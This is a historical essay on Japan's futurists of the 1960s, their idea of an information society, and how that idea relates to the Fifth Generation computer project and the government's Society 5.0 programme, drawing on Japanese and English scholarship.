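# The Japan Society for Futures Studies and the information society: their legacy in Japanese views of AI

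## Who were Japan's futurists, and what did they mean by an information society?

A group of Japanese scholars, planners and writers founded the Japan Society for Futures Studies (Nihon Mirai Gakkai), a learned society, in 1968. They thought that the industrial economy which had rebuilt Japan after the war was turning into something new. Several of them called it an information society (jōhō shakai), meaning a society whose economy and daily life centre on producing and using information rather than goods. They called the transition informatization (jōhōka). Futures studies (miraigaku), the organised study of possible and desirable futures, became an intellectual fashion in Japan around 1967 and went out of fashion within ten years, but the vocabulary of informatization lasted longer. Japanese officials used related terms when they launched the Fifth Generation computer project in 1982 and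 the Society 5.0 programme in 2016. It is harder to establish whether they took the ideas from the futurists or found them elsewhere, and the answer depends on who the futurists were and what exactly they claimed.

### From an Expo study group to a learned society

Five men were central among Japan's futurists. *未来研究の系譜*, a slide history by Wada, one of the Society's directors, lists them as they were in 1967: Umesao Tadao, 47, a scholar of civilisations who had trained as an ecologist; Hayashi Yūjirō, 51, an economic planner; Kawazoe Noboru, 41, an architecture critic; Katō Hidetoshi, 37, a sociologist; and Komatsu Sakyō, 36, a science fiction novelist. They nicknamed themselves the shellfish-eating club.

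Accounts differ on how the group began. Tadokoro (2021), in *平和と繁栄の彼方に*, a study of how people around 1970 imagined the twenty-first century, credits Komatsu with starting a private circle in Kyoto in 1964 to think about the coming world exposition, with Umesao and Katō as companions. In this account, Hayashi and Kawazoe joined only when a separate futures group formed in the autumn of 1966. Volker Elis, in an abstract for the German Institute for Japanese Studies' *Imagined Futures in Japan & Beyond* (2024), puts Umesao at the head of a Kyoto study group, traces the group's information-society concept to 1963, and says the group took the Expo name later. The two accounts are compatible if Umesao's circle already existed and Komatsu gave it a new purpose. They still differ slightly on Hayashi, the government official among the five, whom Elis counts as a member of the Kyoto group.

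They came together partly out of irritation with the Marxists who dominated Japanese universities and journals. Marxism already included an account of the future, so a Marxist had no need to study the subject. Tadokoro suggests that the circle was reacting against this rigidity. Komatsu also wanted to give the Japanese a steadier view of themselves after a century of swinging between national conceit and self-contempt. In *Competing Tomorrows*, Perkins describes a more deliberate political effort by conservative intellectuals, who offered a science of desirable futures to compete with both socialism and the student New Left, and who described Japan's troubles as a failure of imagination that experts could repair. Tadokoro portrays the same people as hobbyists. Perkins has worked in archives and interviewed Japanese futurists, but a group can have a political effect without having begun as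 a political plan.

The hobby quickly became an institution. In 1967 the five edited a book proposing futures studies as a discipline, and the press became so interested that Komatsu later complained of requests for articles on the future of miso and of shares. Perkins reports that in the same year Katō and Hayashi casually suggested that Japan might host the next conference of Mankind 2000, an international futurist committee. Foreign futurologists took the remark seriously, Japan needed an organisation to host the conference, and the Society was founded in 1968. Iwai's 2016 University of Tokyo thesis on forecasting and society, *未来予測と社会の関係性の変化に関する研究*, names the economist Nakayama Ichirō as its president and Hayashi as chairman of its board. The architects Tange Kenzō and Kurokawa Kishō and the sociologist Kōyama Ken'ichi joined from the Tokyo side. In April 1970 the Society held the second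 international futures conference in Kyoto, with participants from 31 countries and daily newspaper coverage. The Osaka Expo, which members of the original circle had helped to design, had opened the month before.

### Umesao's embryo

Umesao published the founding text in the magazine *Hōsō Asahi* in January 1963. SHMJ, an online museum of the Japanese semiconductor industry, gives its title as "The Theory of the Information Industry: Dawn of the Coming Ectodermal Industry Era". "Ectodermal" is a term from embryology, and Umesao's argument depends on it.

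Umesao began by widening the idea of an industry. He counted anyone who sells information in an organised way as part of the information industry, including broadcasters and newspapers but also much older trades such as fortune-telling. He then compared economic history to the development of an animal, whose early embryo has three layers of cells. The inner layer, the endoderm, becomes the gut and the organs of digestion. It corresponds to an agricultural economy, because farming feeds people. The middle layer, the mesoderm, becomes muscle, bone and blood. It corresponds to an industrial economy, because manufacturing and transport multiply the work of muscles. The outer layer, the ectoderm, becomes the skin, sense organs, nerves and brain. It corresponds to an information economy, which would extend the senses and the brain, and which Umesao expected to come next. Agriculture and industry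 would still be needed in such an economy.

Umesao saw that this economy would also need a different explanation of prices, because the cost of making a piece of information explains little about what people pay for it. He compared such payments to the offering a Japanese household makes to a priest, whose size depends on the standing of the priest and the household, and hardly at all on how long the sutra takes to chant.

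The embryo analogy is a weak argument for what must happen, because an embryo follows an inherited programme and nobody has shown that economies do. It does offer an order of importance, in which information is a stage of its own and no longer a service to factories. Umesao's claim to priority also needs some qualification. SHMJ points out that the essay came ten years before the American sociologist Daniel Bell's *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society*, and Tadokoro ranks Umesao among the pioneers worldwide. But the economist Fritz Machlup had published a study of the American knowledge industry in 1962, which Itō (2022) places with Bell's book as a leading empirical treatment of the subject. Umesao was early with the historical scheme, but less so with the observation that information had become big business. The essay was a theory of media and culture, and computers did not prompt it.

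### Hayashi's soft society and Masuda's computopia

Hayashi made the idea usable for planners. He divided the value of any product into a practical function and an informational one. A coat's practical function is to keep its wearer warm, and its informational function lies in its cut, style and maker's name. By his definition, a society becomes informatized as the informational part makes up a growing share of what things cost. This change spans the whole economy and does not depend on any particular machine. Hayashi called it a passage from a "hard" society to a "soft" one, a phrase that Perkins connects with the founders' hopes for social harmony.

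He put the case to foreigners early. *Perspectives on postindustrial society* (Hayashi, 1970), which he edited, collected the papers of a joint American and Japanese symposium held in Tokyo in September 1968, and the American writer Alvin Toffler brought one of his essays to a larger public in the 1972 anthology *The Futurists*. Hayashi did not expect the soft society to arrive on a timetable. As an official he had seen problems that looked trivial when a plan was drafted grow within a few years until they wrecked it, so he promoted scenario writing, in which the forecaster starts from small signs of change and works out what might follow. Although Hayashi's name is associated with the next stage of society, his much later lecture on post-industrial society, *私の脱工業社会論序説* (Hayashi, 2003), grouped Bell's three stages with other linear theories of history and contrasted them with the cyclical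 view of Eastern sages such as Zhuangzi.

Masuda Yoneji (1905–1995) developed the version of the information society that spread furthest abroad. He worked on computerisation and directed the institute that issued *The Plan for Information Society: A National Goal toward the Year 2000* in 1972. The plan proposed public projects including a computerised model city, remote medical care and computer-based schooling. As a national aim, it ranked growth in intellectual creativity above growth in material consumption. New Learning Online's *Yoneji Masuda on the Information Society* lists the plan among Masuda's reports for the Japanese government and reprints part of the theory behind it from his book *The Information Society as Post-Industrial Society* (1980).

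Masuda's stages are hunting, agriculture, industry and information, each brought in by a new "societal technology". He expected computers combined with telecommunications to multiply the production of knowledge, as the steam engine had multiplied the production of goods. Computers would first do work that people already did, then make possible mental work that nobody had been able to do, and finally change social and economic institutions. The "information utility", a public computing infrastructure through which users would produce their own information and share it, would replace the firm and its factory as the central institution of society. Because shared information accumulates instead of being used up, exchange would give way to what Masuda called a synergetic economy, and the voluntary community would replace the enterprise as the most important social group. The society's ethic would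 be self-discipline, social contribution and symbiosis with nature.

Masuda called the best outcome "computopia", but he did not regard it as guaranteed. He contrasted it with an "automated state", in which the same machines are used only to automate and control. Still, he hoped for far more than Umesao or Hayashi did, and his hope rests on the questionable inference that because people can copy information without losing it, its owners will let them.

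The evidence does not show that Masuda, whom writers often call the father of the information society, belonged to the Japan Society for Futures Studies. Iwai, Tadokoro, Perkins and Wada all describe its founding, and none of them names him among the founders or officers. He may have been an ordinary member. But he came to the subject through computing institutes and government commissions, so it is safer to treat his work as a parallel development that shared the circle's vocabulary.

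### How optimistic were they?

The futurists' own writings are more anxious than their reputation in Japanese newspapers of the 1970s, where they were remembered as peddlers of a rosy future. In the 1967 book, Komatsu gave unease as the chief reason for studying the future, because civilisation was changing so fast and on such a scale that people had begun to ask where it would end. Katō proposed imagining a desirable future and reasoning backwards from it to the present, because forward projection had become so unreliable. The founders wrote in the Society's prospectus that modern civilisation carried grave dangers within it, and that the first problem was deciding what counts as desirable.

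Tadokoro finds that Japanese futurists trusted science and cumulative progress less than their Western counterparts did. The best evidence is Umesao's remark that the group had taken up futures studies out of both a very deep trust in science and despair of it. Industrial pollution gave them ample reason for despair. Mercury from a chemical plant had poisoned people at Minamata, and refinery smoke had given residents of Yokkaichi asthma. Tadokoro also draws on a series of nearly fifty programmes about the problems of the decade, which the public broadcaster NHK ran from 1970. Nakayama, the Society's president, commented on the gravity of pollution in a 1970 episode. But the series is a better guide to what educated Japanese were hearing in 1972 than to what the Society believed, because some of its most pessimistic speakers, such as the environmental engineer Ui Jun, were campaigners against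 pollution and not futurists. In one discussion Makino Noboru, a technology forecaster, answered Ui that his generation owed its children a bright picture of the future.

Elis objects to treating the group as if its members all thought alike. Umesao had a theory of history and Hayashi a planner's vision, while Komatsu tended to imagine apocalypse; in his best-known novel, published in 1973, Japan sinks into the sea. Elis argues that these differences influenced the Expo, and that the information society that came out of it was a sociotechnical imaginary (a shared, institutionally backed picture of a desirable future reached through technology) full of inconsistencies. Elis holds that it still shaped later government programmes. Its vagueness may even have helped, since ministries with different aims could support the same phrase. But the inconsistencies also make its influence harder to prove,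 because almost any later programme will resemble some part of the vision.

The boom was short. Iwai counted articles on futures studies in three national newspapers and found none before 1966, a peak in 1970 and then a steep fall. Tadokoro gives most weight to the shocks of the early 1970s, above all the oil crisis of 1973, which turned people's attention from the distant future to immediate worries about fuel. The newspaper record suggests that the decline began somewhat earlier and that the oil crisis completed it. In June 1972 the *Asahi* reported that the boom had already cooled as protests against pollution grew louder after the Expo. In *The Way to Bear Japan's Futures*, Yoshizawa (2014) argues that the Japanese have cared less about what is coming than about how to adapt when it comes, and that a habit of treating politics as taboo weakened futures studies from within. This cultural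 argument may explain why the field left so little behind as a discipline, but it explains the timing less well, because the same culture had produced the boom a few years before.

### A technocrats' utopia?

The most thorough critic in English is the historian Tessa Morris-Suzuki. Her *Beyond Computopia* (1988) uses the study of Japan to develop a theory radically different from that of most Japanese writers on the subject, and its chapter on the official plans is called "The Technocrats' Utopia". She argues that planners presented a programme for Japanese capitalism as a stage of evolution, at a time when heavy industry had run into pollution, rising wages and scarce land. She called the result information capitalism. In her account, once machines do most of the production, profit comes from constant innovation, and firms secure it by taking private ownership of knowledge that society as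 a whole has produced. Masuda hoped that computers would dissolve the enterprise, but on this view they give it a new form of property.

Perkins's research supports one half of this criticism by showing that the founders did have an ideological opponent in mind. The other half, about ownership, is most damaging to Masuda. Later events have supported it, since private companies rather than public utilities came to run most of the world's computing.

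Looking back after fifty years, however, Tadokoro judges that the theorists of informatization foresaw the direction of the following decades far better than the technological utopians did, and better than the Marxists who expected capitalism to collapse. Masuda's book replaces firms with voluntary communities, so it cannot fairly be called an argument for business interests. Itō separates the Marxist critics, who attacked the theory as ideology and proposed no communication policy, from the non-Marxist ones, who accepted that an information society was forming but worried about surveillance and unequal access. Those worries informed policy. The theory seems to have been right about where the economy was heading but naive about who would benefit.

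### The idea enters government

Hayashi worked inside the government, as head of the research institute of the Economic Planning Agency, which drew up long-range economic plans. In 1966 he was a leading member of the group there that produced a report on Japan twenty years ahead. In 1969 the agency published a report whose English title was *Japan's Information Society: Themes and Visions*. That year, an advisory council to the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which ran industrial policy, set out measures to promote informatization. Masuda's plan followed in 1972, within a decade of Umesao's essay.

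The Institute for Future Technology opened in February 1971 with the approval of the government's Science and Technology Agency, and Hayashi became its first director. Wada's chronology shows that groups other than the futurists also contributed to its founding. An association of engineers and industrialists, formed in 1967 out of an older network of technical officials, set up a group on forecasting methods in 1968. In 1969 an industrial mission toured the United States and came home convinced that Japan needed a think tank for technology. The institute brought Hayashi's circle together with people who wanted forecasts for practical reasons and would probably have sought them anyway.

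One product of this alliance, a national forecast that the Science and Technology Agency began in 1971, outlived the boom. It used the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation in California devised in the 1950s. Organisers send experts the same questionnaire several times, showing them the group's answers between rounds, until opinion settles. The agency and its successors have repeated the forecast about every five years, and Iwai regards these surveys as the surviving part of futures studies. Hayashi sat on the committee for the fourth survey, whose forecasts included a space robot with advanced artificial intelligence.

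The strongest evidence that the circle influenced later policy is shared people and institutions, as in Hayashi's career. If the same person sat in the Society and on a government committee, ideas could pass from one to the other, though this does not prove that they did. Documents are another kind of evidence, such as a text that cites an earlier one or a report that a ministry commissions and then acts on. Shared concepts are the weakest evidence, because by the mid-1970s a Japanese official could have learned about the stages of society from Bell, whose book appeared in Japanese in 1975, as easily as from Umesao or Masuda.

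## Did the information-society idea shape the Fifth Generation computer project?

In October 1981, engineers working with MITI told a conference in Tokyo that Japan's Fifth Generation project would build a new kind of computer for the 1990s. The first four generations of computers were defined by their components, which were vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and chips holding many thousands of circuits. The fifth would be defined by its ability to reason from stored knowledge. Much of the planners' explanation of why Japan needed such a machine came from the idea of an information society, which they credited to an American when they named a source. The idea had far less influence on the machine's design.

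### What the planners wanted the computer to do

The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body that government and industry had set up in 1967, hosted the conference. From 1979 a JIPDEC committee organised by MITI's electronics policy division spent two years working out what computers Japan would need. Moto-oka Tōru, an engineer at the University of Tokyo, chaired the committee and edited the conference proceedings, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems* (1982). He put the committee's preliminary report first, as the keynote, followed by a paper on social needs by Karatsu Hajime, a managing director in the Matsushita electronics group, and then the papers on knowledge processing and computer architecture.

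The committee gave the new computer four social tasks in JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). The first was to raise productivity in farming, fishing, distribution and public services, which had lagged behind Japan's automated factories. The second was to strengthen Japan in international competition and cooperation. The committee argued that Japan, which was short of land, food and oil but had many educated workers, should cultivate information as a resource comparable to food and energy. The third was to save energy, partly by shifting the economy towards industries that use little of it. The fourth was to help with an ageing population through medical information systems, health management and lifelong education.

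Masuda's plan also included medicine and schooling, and the committee's phrase "social utilities" is close to his information utility. But the committee's four tasks reflected the concerns of a trading nation that had lived through two oil shocks. They did not call for a change in people's values and would not have displaced any companies, whereas Masuda had hoped that companies would be replaced altogether.

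The committee's subgroup on social conditions explained its reasoning more fully in JIPDEC's *第5世代の電子計算機に関する調査研究報告書* (1980), which opens with a chapter called "A Desirable Society". The subgroup observed that consuming food and energy depletes them, whereas information grows. Masuda's economics has the same premise, but the subgroup credited "Daniel Bell and others" with identifying the shift to an information society. Its members wrote that the future is something to create rather than predict, so they first described a desirable Japan, then looked for the bottlenecks preventing it, and then asked which of them information technology could remove. Katō had recommended much the same procedure in 1967, but the subgroup gave its own reason, that forecasts since the war had nearly always been too low because forecasters had extended the past.

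One of its examples shows how practical the vision had become. If traffic lights change in step with the flow of cars, a thirty-minute journey can take fifteen and the same road can carry 30 per cent more vehicles. Widening the road to get the same result would cost billions of yen, while coordinating the lights would cost only tens of millions. The subgroup called the wider road a hardware solution and the lights a software one. This is Hayashi's contrast between hard and soft, though by 1980 any computer engineer would have used those words.

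The idea of stages mattered most for what it implied about Japan's place in the world. The subgroup wrote that Japan had chased and overtaken the leading countries in industrial society, and that on the way to the information society it would be in front, with others chasing it. A theory in which history moves on to a new stage is attractive to a country that has just caught up in the old one, and it made a large investment in basic research look like the obvious next step. The subgroup also conceded that its social tasks might not be vivid enough to win public support, and suggested some that were easier to grasp, such as home shopping and the automatic translation of Japanese. To that extent, the social needs were meant to persuade the public as well as to provide a starting point for design.

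The project's own researchers later made the connection explicit in *Fifth-generation computer systems and their impact on society* (Doi, Furukawa and Fuchi 1989), which gave the project's goal as computers that could serve as the foundation of an advanced information society in the 1990s. Furukawa Kōichi and Fuchi Kazuhiro had both helped to plan the project, so they were in a position to know. But the phrase was routine by then. Almost the same sentence about the formation of an information society appears in the March 1980 preface and in the prefaces to two JIPDEC reports, the interim summary *第5世代の電子計算機に関する調査研究中間成果報告(要旨編)* (1980) and the research plan *第5世代のコンピュータ 研究開発計画* (1982). This repetition is much better evidence of what officials found acceptable than of what the engineers had in mind.

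### The 1974 collection and other links

JIPDEC is also the most direct link back to the debate about the information society. Its *情報化・情報処理に関する資料〔I〕* (December 1974) gathered proposals from outside experts. In the first, a contributor who wanted to rescue information-society theory criticized earlier versions of it. Theorists, the contributor wrote, had described the stages of society as a simple succession, as if industry would disappear, when information was adding a layer to the economy and rearranging the others. The contributor also faulted them for neglecting harmful side effects and for starting from machines and their suppliers instead of social needs. They had hardly asked what would be distinctive about an information society in Japan, and they had no investment plan for reaching one.

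The harmful effects were information overload, the declining quality of mass media and, at worst, a totalitarian "managed society". The contributor wanted some areas of life kept free of informatization. Another proposal in the volume covered AI systems for problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and judged that they would not come into use before the second half of the 1980s. According to this proposal, the information society would flourish once people and computers could coexist (*kyōzon*, a near-synonym of the later *kyōsei*), with people forming hypotheses from incomplete data while computers sorted and compared it in bulk. The volume also included a scheme for a "computer peace corps" of young Japanese engineers in developing countries. A companion volume, JIPDEC's *情報化・情報処理に関する資料〔II〕* (1974), covered systems for medicine, education, government, pollution and disaster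 prevention.

JIPDEC listed no contributors in the first volume's contents or colophon, so we cannot tell from the collection whether members of the Society wrote any of it. The 1979 planners did part of what the 1974 critic had asked by forming a subgroup on social conditions and beginning from needs. This is suggestive because both came from the same organisation, but it is weak evidence, since anyone seeking public money for a ten-year computer project would have had to say how society would benefit.

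The institutional links are firmer. In April 1976 JIPDEC merged with two other bodies, one of which, the Nihon Jōhō Kaihatsu Kyōkai, was probably the institute behind Masuda's 1972 plan. That plan came from a Nihon Keiei Jōhō Kaihatsu Kyōkai, whose name differs only by the word "Keiei". If they were the same body, the organisation that planned the Fifth Generation had absorbed the one that planned the information society. One of the 22 members of the main committee in 1980, Matsui Konomu, also managed research at Hayashi's old institute, the Institute for Future Technology.

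None of the five men of the original circle was on the committee. Half of the ten members of the smaller task group came from the Electrotechnical Laboratory, MITI's own research institute for electronics. The idea therefore had a way into the planning, but the people who chose the design were computer scientists with technical reasons for choosing it. Ideas also reached the planners from outside Japan. In JIPDEC's *第5世代のコンピュータ 要旨編* (1982), they described the project's background as a society moving from standardisation and centralisation to varied products, energy sources, values and media, which is very close to the argument of Toffler's *The Third Wave* (1980).

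### Reasoning with facts and rules

Existing computers were fast at arithmetic, but a programmer had to spell out each step, and software had come to cost more than hardware. In response, the planners wanted people to state what they knew and what they wanted to find out, eventually in ordinary speech, and the machine to work out the steps.

Logic programming goes some way towards this. The programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by looking for a proof. Prolog, the best-known language of the kind, came from Marseille in the early 1970s, and Fuchi's group at the Electrotechnical Laboratory took it up while most American AI laboratories were using a different language, Lisp. A program about care for the elderly could begin like this:

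```
over_75(tanaka).
lives_alone(tanaka).
needs_visit(X) :- over_75(X), lives_alone(X).
```

The first two lines are facts. The third is a rule that any person X needs a visit if X is over 75 and X lives alone. In the rule, ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". When a user asks whether Tanaka needs a visit, the computer matches the question to the rule's conclusion, which sets X to Tanaka. It then has to check whether Tanaka is over 75 and whether Tanaka lives alone, and it finds both answers among the facts. From these it concludes that Tanaka needs a visit, although nobody had entered that as a fact.

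The match has to come first and the conclusion last, but the two checks in between don't depend on each other, so two processors can do them at the same time. If the user instead asks who in the town needs a visit, the rule could apply to any resident over 75, and a machine with hundreds of processors can test hundreds of residents at once.

Engineers measured speed in logical inferences per second, an inference being roughly one step of matching a question to a rule. In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (1984), the computer scientist Brian Gaines reported that the project aimed to build a sequential machine that could perform 30,000 inferences a second by December 1983, and ultimately a parallel one that could perform a billion. The project depended heavily on parallel machines because no single processor of the time could come near a billion.

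Working in parallel meant giving up part of the convenience that had made logic attractive for programming. When one rule fails, Prolog goes back and tries another, and it is hard to coordinate hundreds of processors that are all backtracking. The project's researchers therefore moved to languages in which the computer chooses one suitable rule and never returns to the alternatives. These languages ran well on many processors, but when a problem required searching through alternatives, the programmer had to write the search by hand.

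### What Japan spent and what it got

Work started in April 1982 at ICOT, a new institute that MITI and the computer makers set up for the project. Some writers date the project to 1981, when it was announced. End dates also differ because the ten-year programme held its closing conference in June 1992, but MITI paid for smaller follow-on work until 1995. Gaines counted 40 researchers at the start, on loan from industry, and ICOT later had about 100. Neither number includes the engineers who built the machines in company laboratories.

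Accounts of the cost differ even more. The government spent about 54 billion yen over the ten years. That was about $215 million at the 1982 exchange rate and about $425 million at the 1992 rate, because the yen had roughly doubled in value. The $850 million figure that circulated abroad in the early 1980s was a forecast that assumed large contributions from industry, but MITI ended up paying almost the whole cost.

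ICOT and its contractors built most of the machinery they had planned. They produced a series of workstations that ran logic programs directly, then several parallel inference machines, the largest with 512 processors. They also wrote an operating system for the parallel machines in ICOT's own parallel language. These machines reached speeds on the order of a hundred million inferences a second, about a tenth of the ultimate target that Gaines reported. Researchers used them for legal reasoning and to compare protein sequences, and settled some open questions in algebra with a theorem-proving program.

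Japan did not get the computer that the committee had described to the public, which anybody could talk to and which could translate between languages and advise like an expert. ICOT concentrated on architecture and did little direct work on the human side of computing. By 1985 the Science and Technology Agency had its own proposal for research on the human side, which the Japanese press called the sixth generation.

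### Public good or national advantage?

The historian Colin Garvey has made the strongest case that the project's central aims were social. In *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* (2019), Garvey calls it the first large national AI programme free of both military influence and corporate profit motives. Garvey describes the project as open, international and directed at public goods, and says American computer experts cast it as an economic threat. In *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (2020), Garvey says its announcement set off an international race that lasted more than a decade.

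The claim of openness is well supported. Researchers from the United States and Europe gave six invited lectures at the 1981 conference. JIPDEC published the preliminary report in English and reprinted its summary in an English bulletin. Americans could look up the committee's members in the National Research Council's *International Developments in Computer Science* (1982). In 1992 MITI offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. The programme was also civilian, whereas the Pentagon funded its American counterpart, the Strategic Computing Initiative.

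The claim that the project had no commercial motives is less convincing. Ten of the 22 members of the main committee worked for private companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba. The committee wrote in its report that the work would give Japan "a means of bargaining power" and help the country meet international competition. The project had no products to sell, but governments often fund early research because companies will benefit later. The planners seem to have believed in both the public and the national benefits, and to have seen no need to choose between them.

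Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, an outline of research at the University of Tokyo, describes the project as a decade-long effort to overtake the American computer industry. This explanation is too broad. Gaines points out that MITI began a separate programme in January 1982 to build very fast numerical computers that would compete with American supercomputers, and that journalists confused the two. MITI would not have needed logic programming if it had only wanted to take an existing market from the Americans. Gaines suggests a commercial motive that fits the design better. He argues that chip makers were heading for a surplus that only consumers could absorb, and that consumers would buy computers only if they could use them without training, which explains the interest in speech, pictures and everyday language. This is an ingenious explanation, but it is an outsider's reconstruction.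 The committee mentioned better chips as something that made the project possible, and did not describe them as a surplus that had to be sold.

There is better evidence, in the planners' own words, that they wanted Japan to be seen as original. Japan's largest manufacturers had grown by making machines that ran IBM's software, and foreigners accused them of living off other people's research. The committee wrote that Japan no longer needed to chase more advanced countries and should set goals of "leadership and creativity". The subgroup on social conditions went further and wrote that Japan had to convince the world of its ingenuity by 1990 with original technology. This motive also explains why MITI chose a risky design that no other country was building. The four social tasks do not explain that choice, because better software on conventional machines could have served farmers, hospitals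 and traffic departments sooner.

In *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (1987), the linguist J. Marshall Unger gave quite a different explanation, tracing Japan's interest in AI to its writing system. Written Japanese mixes two syllabaries with thousands of characters of Chinese origin, which makes typing, sorting and indexing laborious. Unger argued that the Japanese hoped intelligent machines would relieve them of this work, and that it was a fallacy to expect technology to solve a problem caused by the script itself.

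Unger's argument explains the appeal of machines that could listen and read, but not a decade of work on parallel inference. JIPDEC was already studying standard computer codes for Japanese characters in 1976, and the committee put input by speech, image and document near the top of its list of requirements. But Toshiba had been selling a word processor since 1979 on which a typist entered a word by its sound and the machine offered the characters. Ordinary word processors were therefore already starting to solve the worst of the typing problem before ICOT opened.

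### Did the project fail?

*The New York Times* reported in June 1992 that the project had missed many of its goals and had produced little that Japan's computer industry wanted. Most later accounts agree. Companies saw little reason to buy special hardware for logic programming because ordinary workstations had improved so fast. American makers of specialized Lisp machines had already run into the same problem.

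Garvey objects that this verdict rests on commercial success, though the project had planned no commercial products. The Americans had wrongly expected a trade war, and when none came they concluded that Japan had lost. Garvey links this change of judgement to a wider change, in which American science moved from state funding towards private research and people came to judge public programmes by what they sold.

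The objection is fair, but the project also fell short by its planners' own standard. The committee wrote in 1981 that it expected fifth-generation computers to be in wide use in the 1990s, and the four social tasks depended on that. Hardly anyone outside research laboratories ever used one. The planners did better with their other aims. They wanted to test whether Japan could organise original research, and ICOT trained a generation of computer scientists and produced work on parallel languages that foreign specialists respected. They also wanted Japan to take the lead in computing, and for a few years other governments did follow it. Gaines wrote at the time that the announcement gave AI research a standing it had lacked in the West.

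By the late 1990s, personal computers, mobile phones and the internet had become the foundation of Japan's information society, rather than the Fifth Generation project's technology. Machines eventually became able to converse and translate mostly because engineers trained them on enormous quantities of text and speech. The facts and rules that ICOT had expected people to write down played very little part.

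## Does Society 5.0 descend from the information society of the 1960s?

In January 2016 the Japanese cabinet named the society that should follow the information society "Society 5.0" in the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, the government's research policy for the next five years. The planners traced their idea to international organisations and new technology. The study of future societies that the Cabinet Office commissioned for the plan relied on recent forecasts, many of them foreign, rather than on Japanese writing of the 1960s. The official list of earlier stages is nevertheless the same as Masuda's, which makes the idea look descended from the futurists.

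### Sensors, AI and an air conditioner

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which the prime minister chairs, drew up the plan, whose goal was a "super smart society" that would supply people with the goods and services they need, at the right time and in the right amounts, whatever their age, sex, region or language. At first, "Society 5.0" referred to the effort to create this society. Harayama Yūko, a member of the council, explained this in an interview for Hitachi's *Japan's Science and Technology Policies for Addressing Global Social Challenges*, and called the wording "just a starting point". The name soon came to mean the society itself. The Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0* defines it as a human-centred (ningen chūshin) society that reconciles economic growth with solving social problems by closely integrating cyberspace and physical space.

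*Society 5.0 Envisioned on the Frontispiece*, from Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT), describes the integration as a loop. Sensors and other devices collect data about the physical world. Computers store the data, and AI analyses it and simulates the effects of different choices. People or machines then act on the results, which changes the physical world and produces new data. The Cabinet Office wants every element of society to have a "digital twin", a working computer model on which planners can try changes before making them in the real world.

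An example in *Society 5.0 と人格なき統治* ("Society 5.0 and Rule without Persons"), by Oya, a law professor at Keio University, shows how the loop differs from older automation. Early air conditioners blew air at the temperature the user chose. In a sunny room, air at 20 degrees might not cool the room to a comfortable 26, so the user had to keep lowering the setting. Later machines let the user set the room temperature to 26 degrees, then measured the room and adjusted themselves. Newer ones also track people's skin temperature and movements to work out whether they feel hot or cold, and choose the temperature without being told. This helps babies, sick people, anyone asleep, and old people who do not notice that they are overheating. It also saves electricity by not cooling a room that is already cool enough.

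The journalist Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times, explains Society 5.0 using a thermostat, the ordinary machine that holds a room at 26 degrees. Krikke calls Society 5.0 a cybernetic vision, after the science of communication, feedback and control, with AI as a service inside the feedback loop. Someone still has to set a thermostat's temperature, and Oya is more interested in the newest machine, which doesn't need anyone to choose the temperature.

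### How the definition changed

When the cabinet adopted the Sixth Plan in March 2021, it kept the loop but changed the purpose of Society 5.0. The new society was to be sustainable, safe and resilient against threats, and to let each person achieve well-being in their own way. The change was partly a response to the pandemic and partly to disappointment with digitalisation. In the plan's official outline, the government admitted that digitalisation had become an end in itself and had mostly made existing work more efficient. The government also wanted the humanities and social sciences to help design the new society.

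The Seventh Basic Plan, which runs from fiscal 2026 to 2030, puts Society 5.0 in the background. The cabinet adopted the plan on 27 March 2026 and wrote in it that it had the "existing" Society 5.0 in mind. Its two-paragraph definition of the society it wanted keeps the aims of solving social problems and supporting each person's well-being, and adds national security and a "strong economy". The definition does not mention human-centredness or the integration of cyberspace and physical space. Jiji Press' *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026) reported that the plan was the first basic plan to call for research on technology with both civilian and military uses.

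The role of AI has changed too. In the loop, AI was the step between the sensor and the service, while the 2026 plan treats it mainly as a way of doing science and a field in which states compete. Japan had fallen from fourth to thirteenth in the world for highly cited research papers, and the cabinet blamed this partly on the country's slow digital conversion. It wants AI to be used at every stage of research, from forming hypotheses to analysing data. The official outline of the Seventh Plan lists AI and advanced robots among six national strategic technologies, alongside quantum technology, semiconductors and communications, biotechnology and healthcare, fusion, and space. In the draft annual strategy of July 2026, officials aimed to create 3,000 uses of AI in science within three years and to increase the shared computing power behind them at least tenfold by 2030.

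The phrase "Society 5.0" is still in use. The business federation Keidanren has proposed a "Society 5.0+" for 2040, according to background papers on the Cabinet Office's website. In a July 2026 document, the education and science ministry described creating more cities that would achieve Society 5.0 ahead of the rest of the country, though it may have been summarising the outgoing plan. However, an earlier annual strategy from the Cabinet Office had an annex on realising Society 5.0, and the contents of the 2026 draft don't list one.

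### Are the stages Masuda's?

The Cabinet Office numbers hunting society as 1.0, agricultural society as 2.0, industrial society as 3.0 and information society as 4.0. Masuda listed the same four in the same order. Umesao, Bell and Toffler each had only three stages, in Umesao's case because his analogy with the embryo began with agriculture. Masuda's scheme is therefore the closest match among the well-known ones. This is weak evidence of borrowing, because hunting, farming and industry are the textbook order of human history, and anyone who adds computers to the end will arrive at the same list.

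The main novelty is that the information society, which Umesao and Masuda wrote about as the society to come, had by 2016 become the one Japan should leave behind. It is doubtful that Society 5.0 is a different kind of society. Harayama described it as "an information society built upon Society 4.0". In Umesao's terms, sensors would belong with the skin and sense organs, and AI with the brain, so Society 5.0 would be a mature form of his information economy.

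Oya makes the best case that Society 5.0 really differs from the information society. Industrial society made goods cheap and plentiful, but it could seldom send information far without attaching it to a physical good, as when news was printed on paper. In the information society, people can read the news on a telephone, but the worlds of goods and information remained separate, with human beings carrying messages between them. Society 5.0 would join the two directly, with sensors bringing information in and robots carrying decisions out. Neither Umesao nor Masuda treated this as a separate stage. Oya also points out that each stage adds to the earlier ones rather than replacing them, since farming continued after the industrial revolution. Umesao and the contributor to JIPDEC's 1974 collection had already said this, but Oya does not cite them.

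The two visions also give people different roles. In Masuda's vision, citizens would produce and share information themselves. In Society 5.0's loop, much of the information comes from people simply being present. Harayama did want citizens, especially women and the young, to help develop the concept. The Cabinet Office also promises them a central role in decisions, a promise that is closer to Masuda's vision than the technology is.

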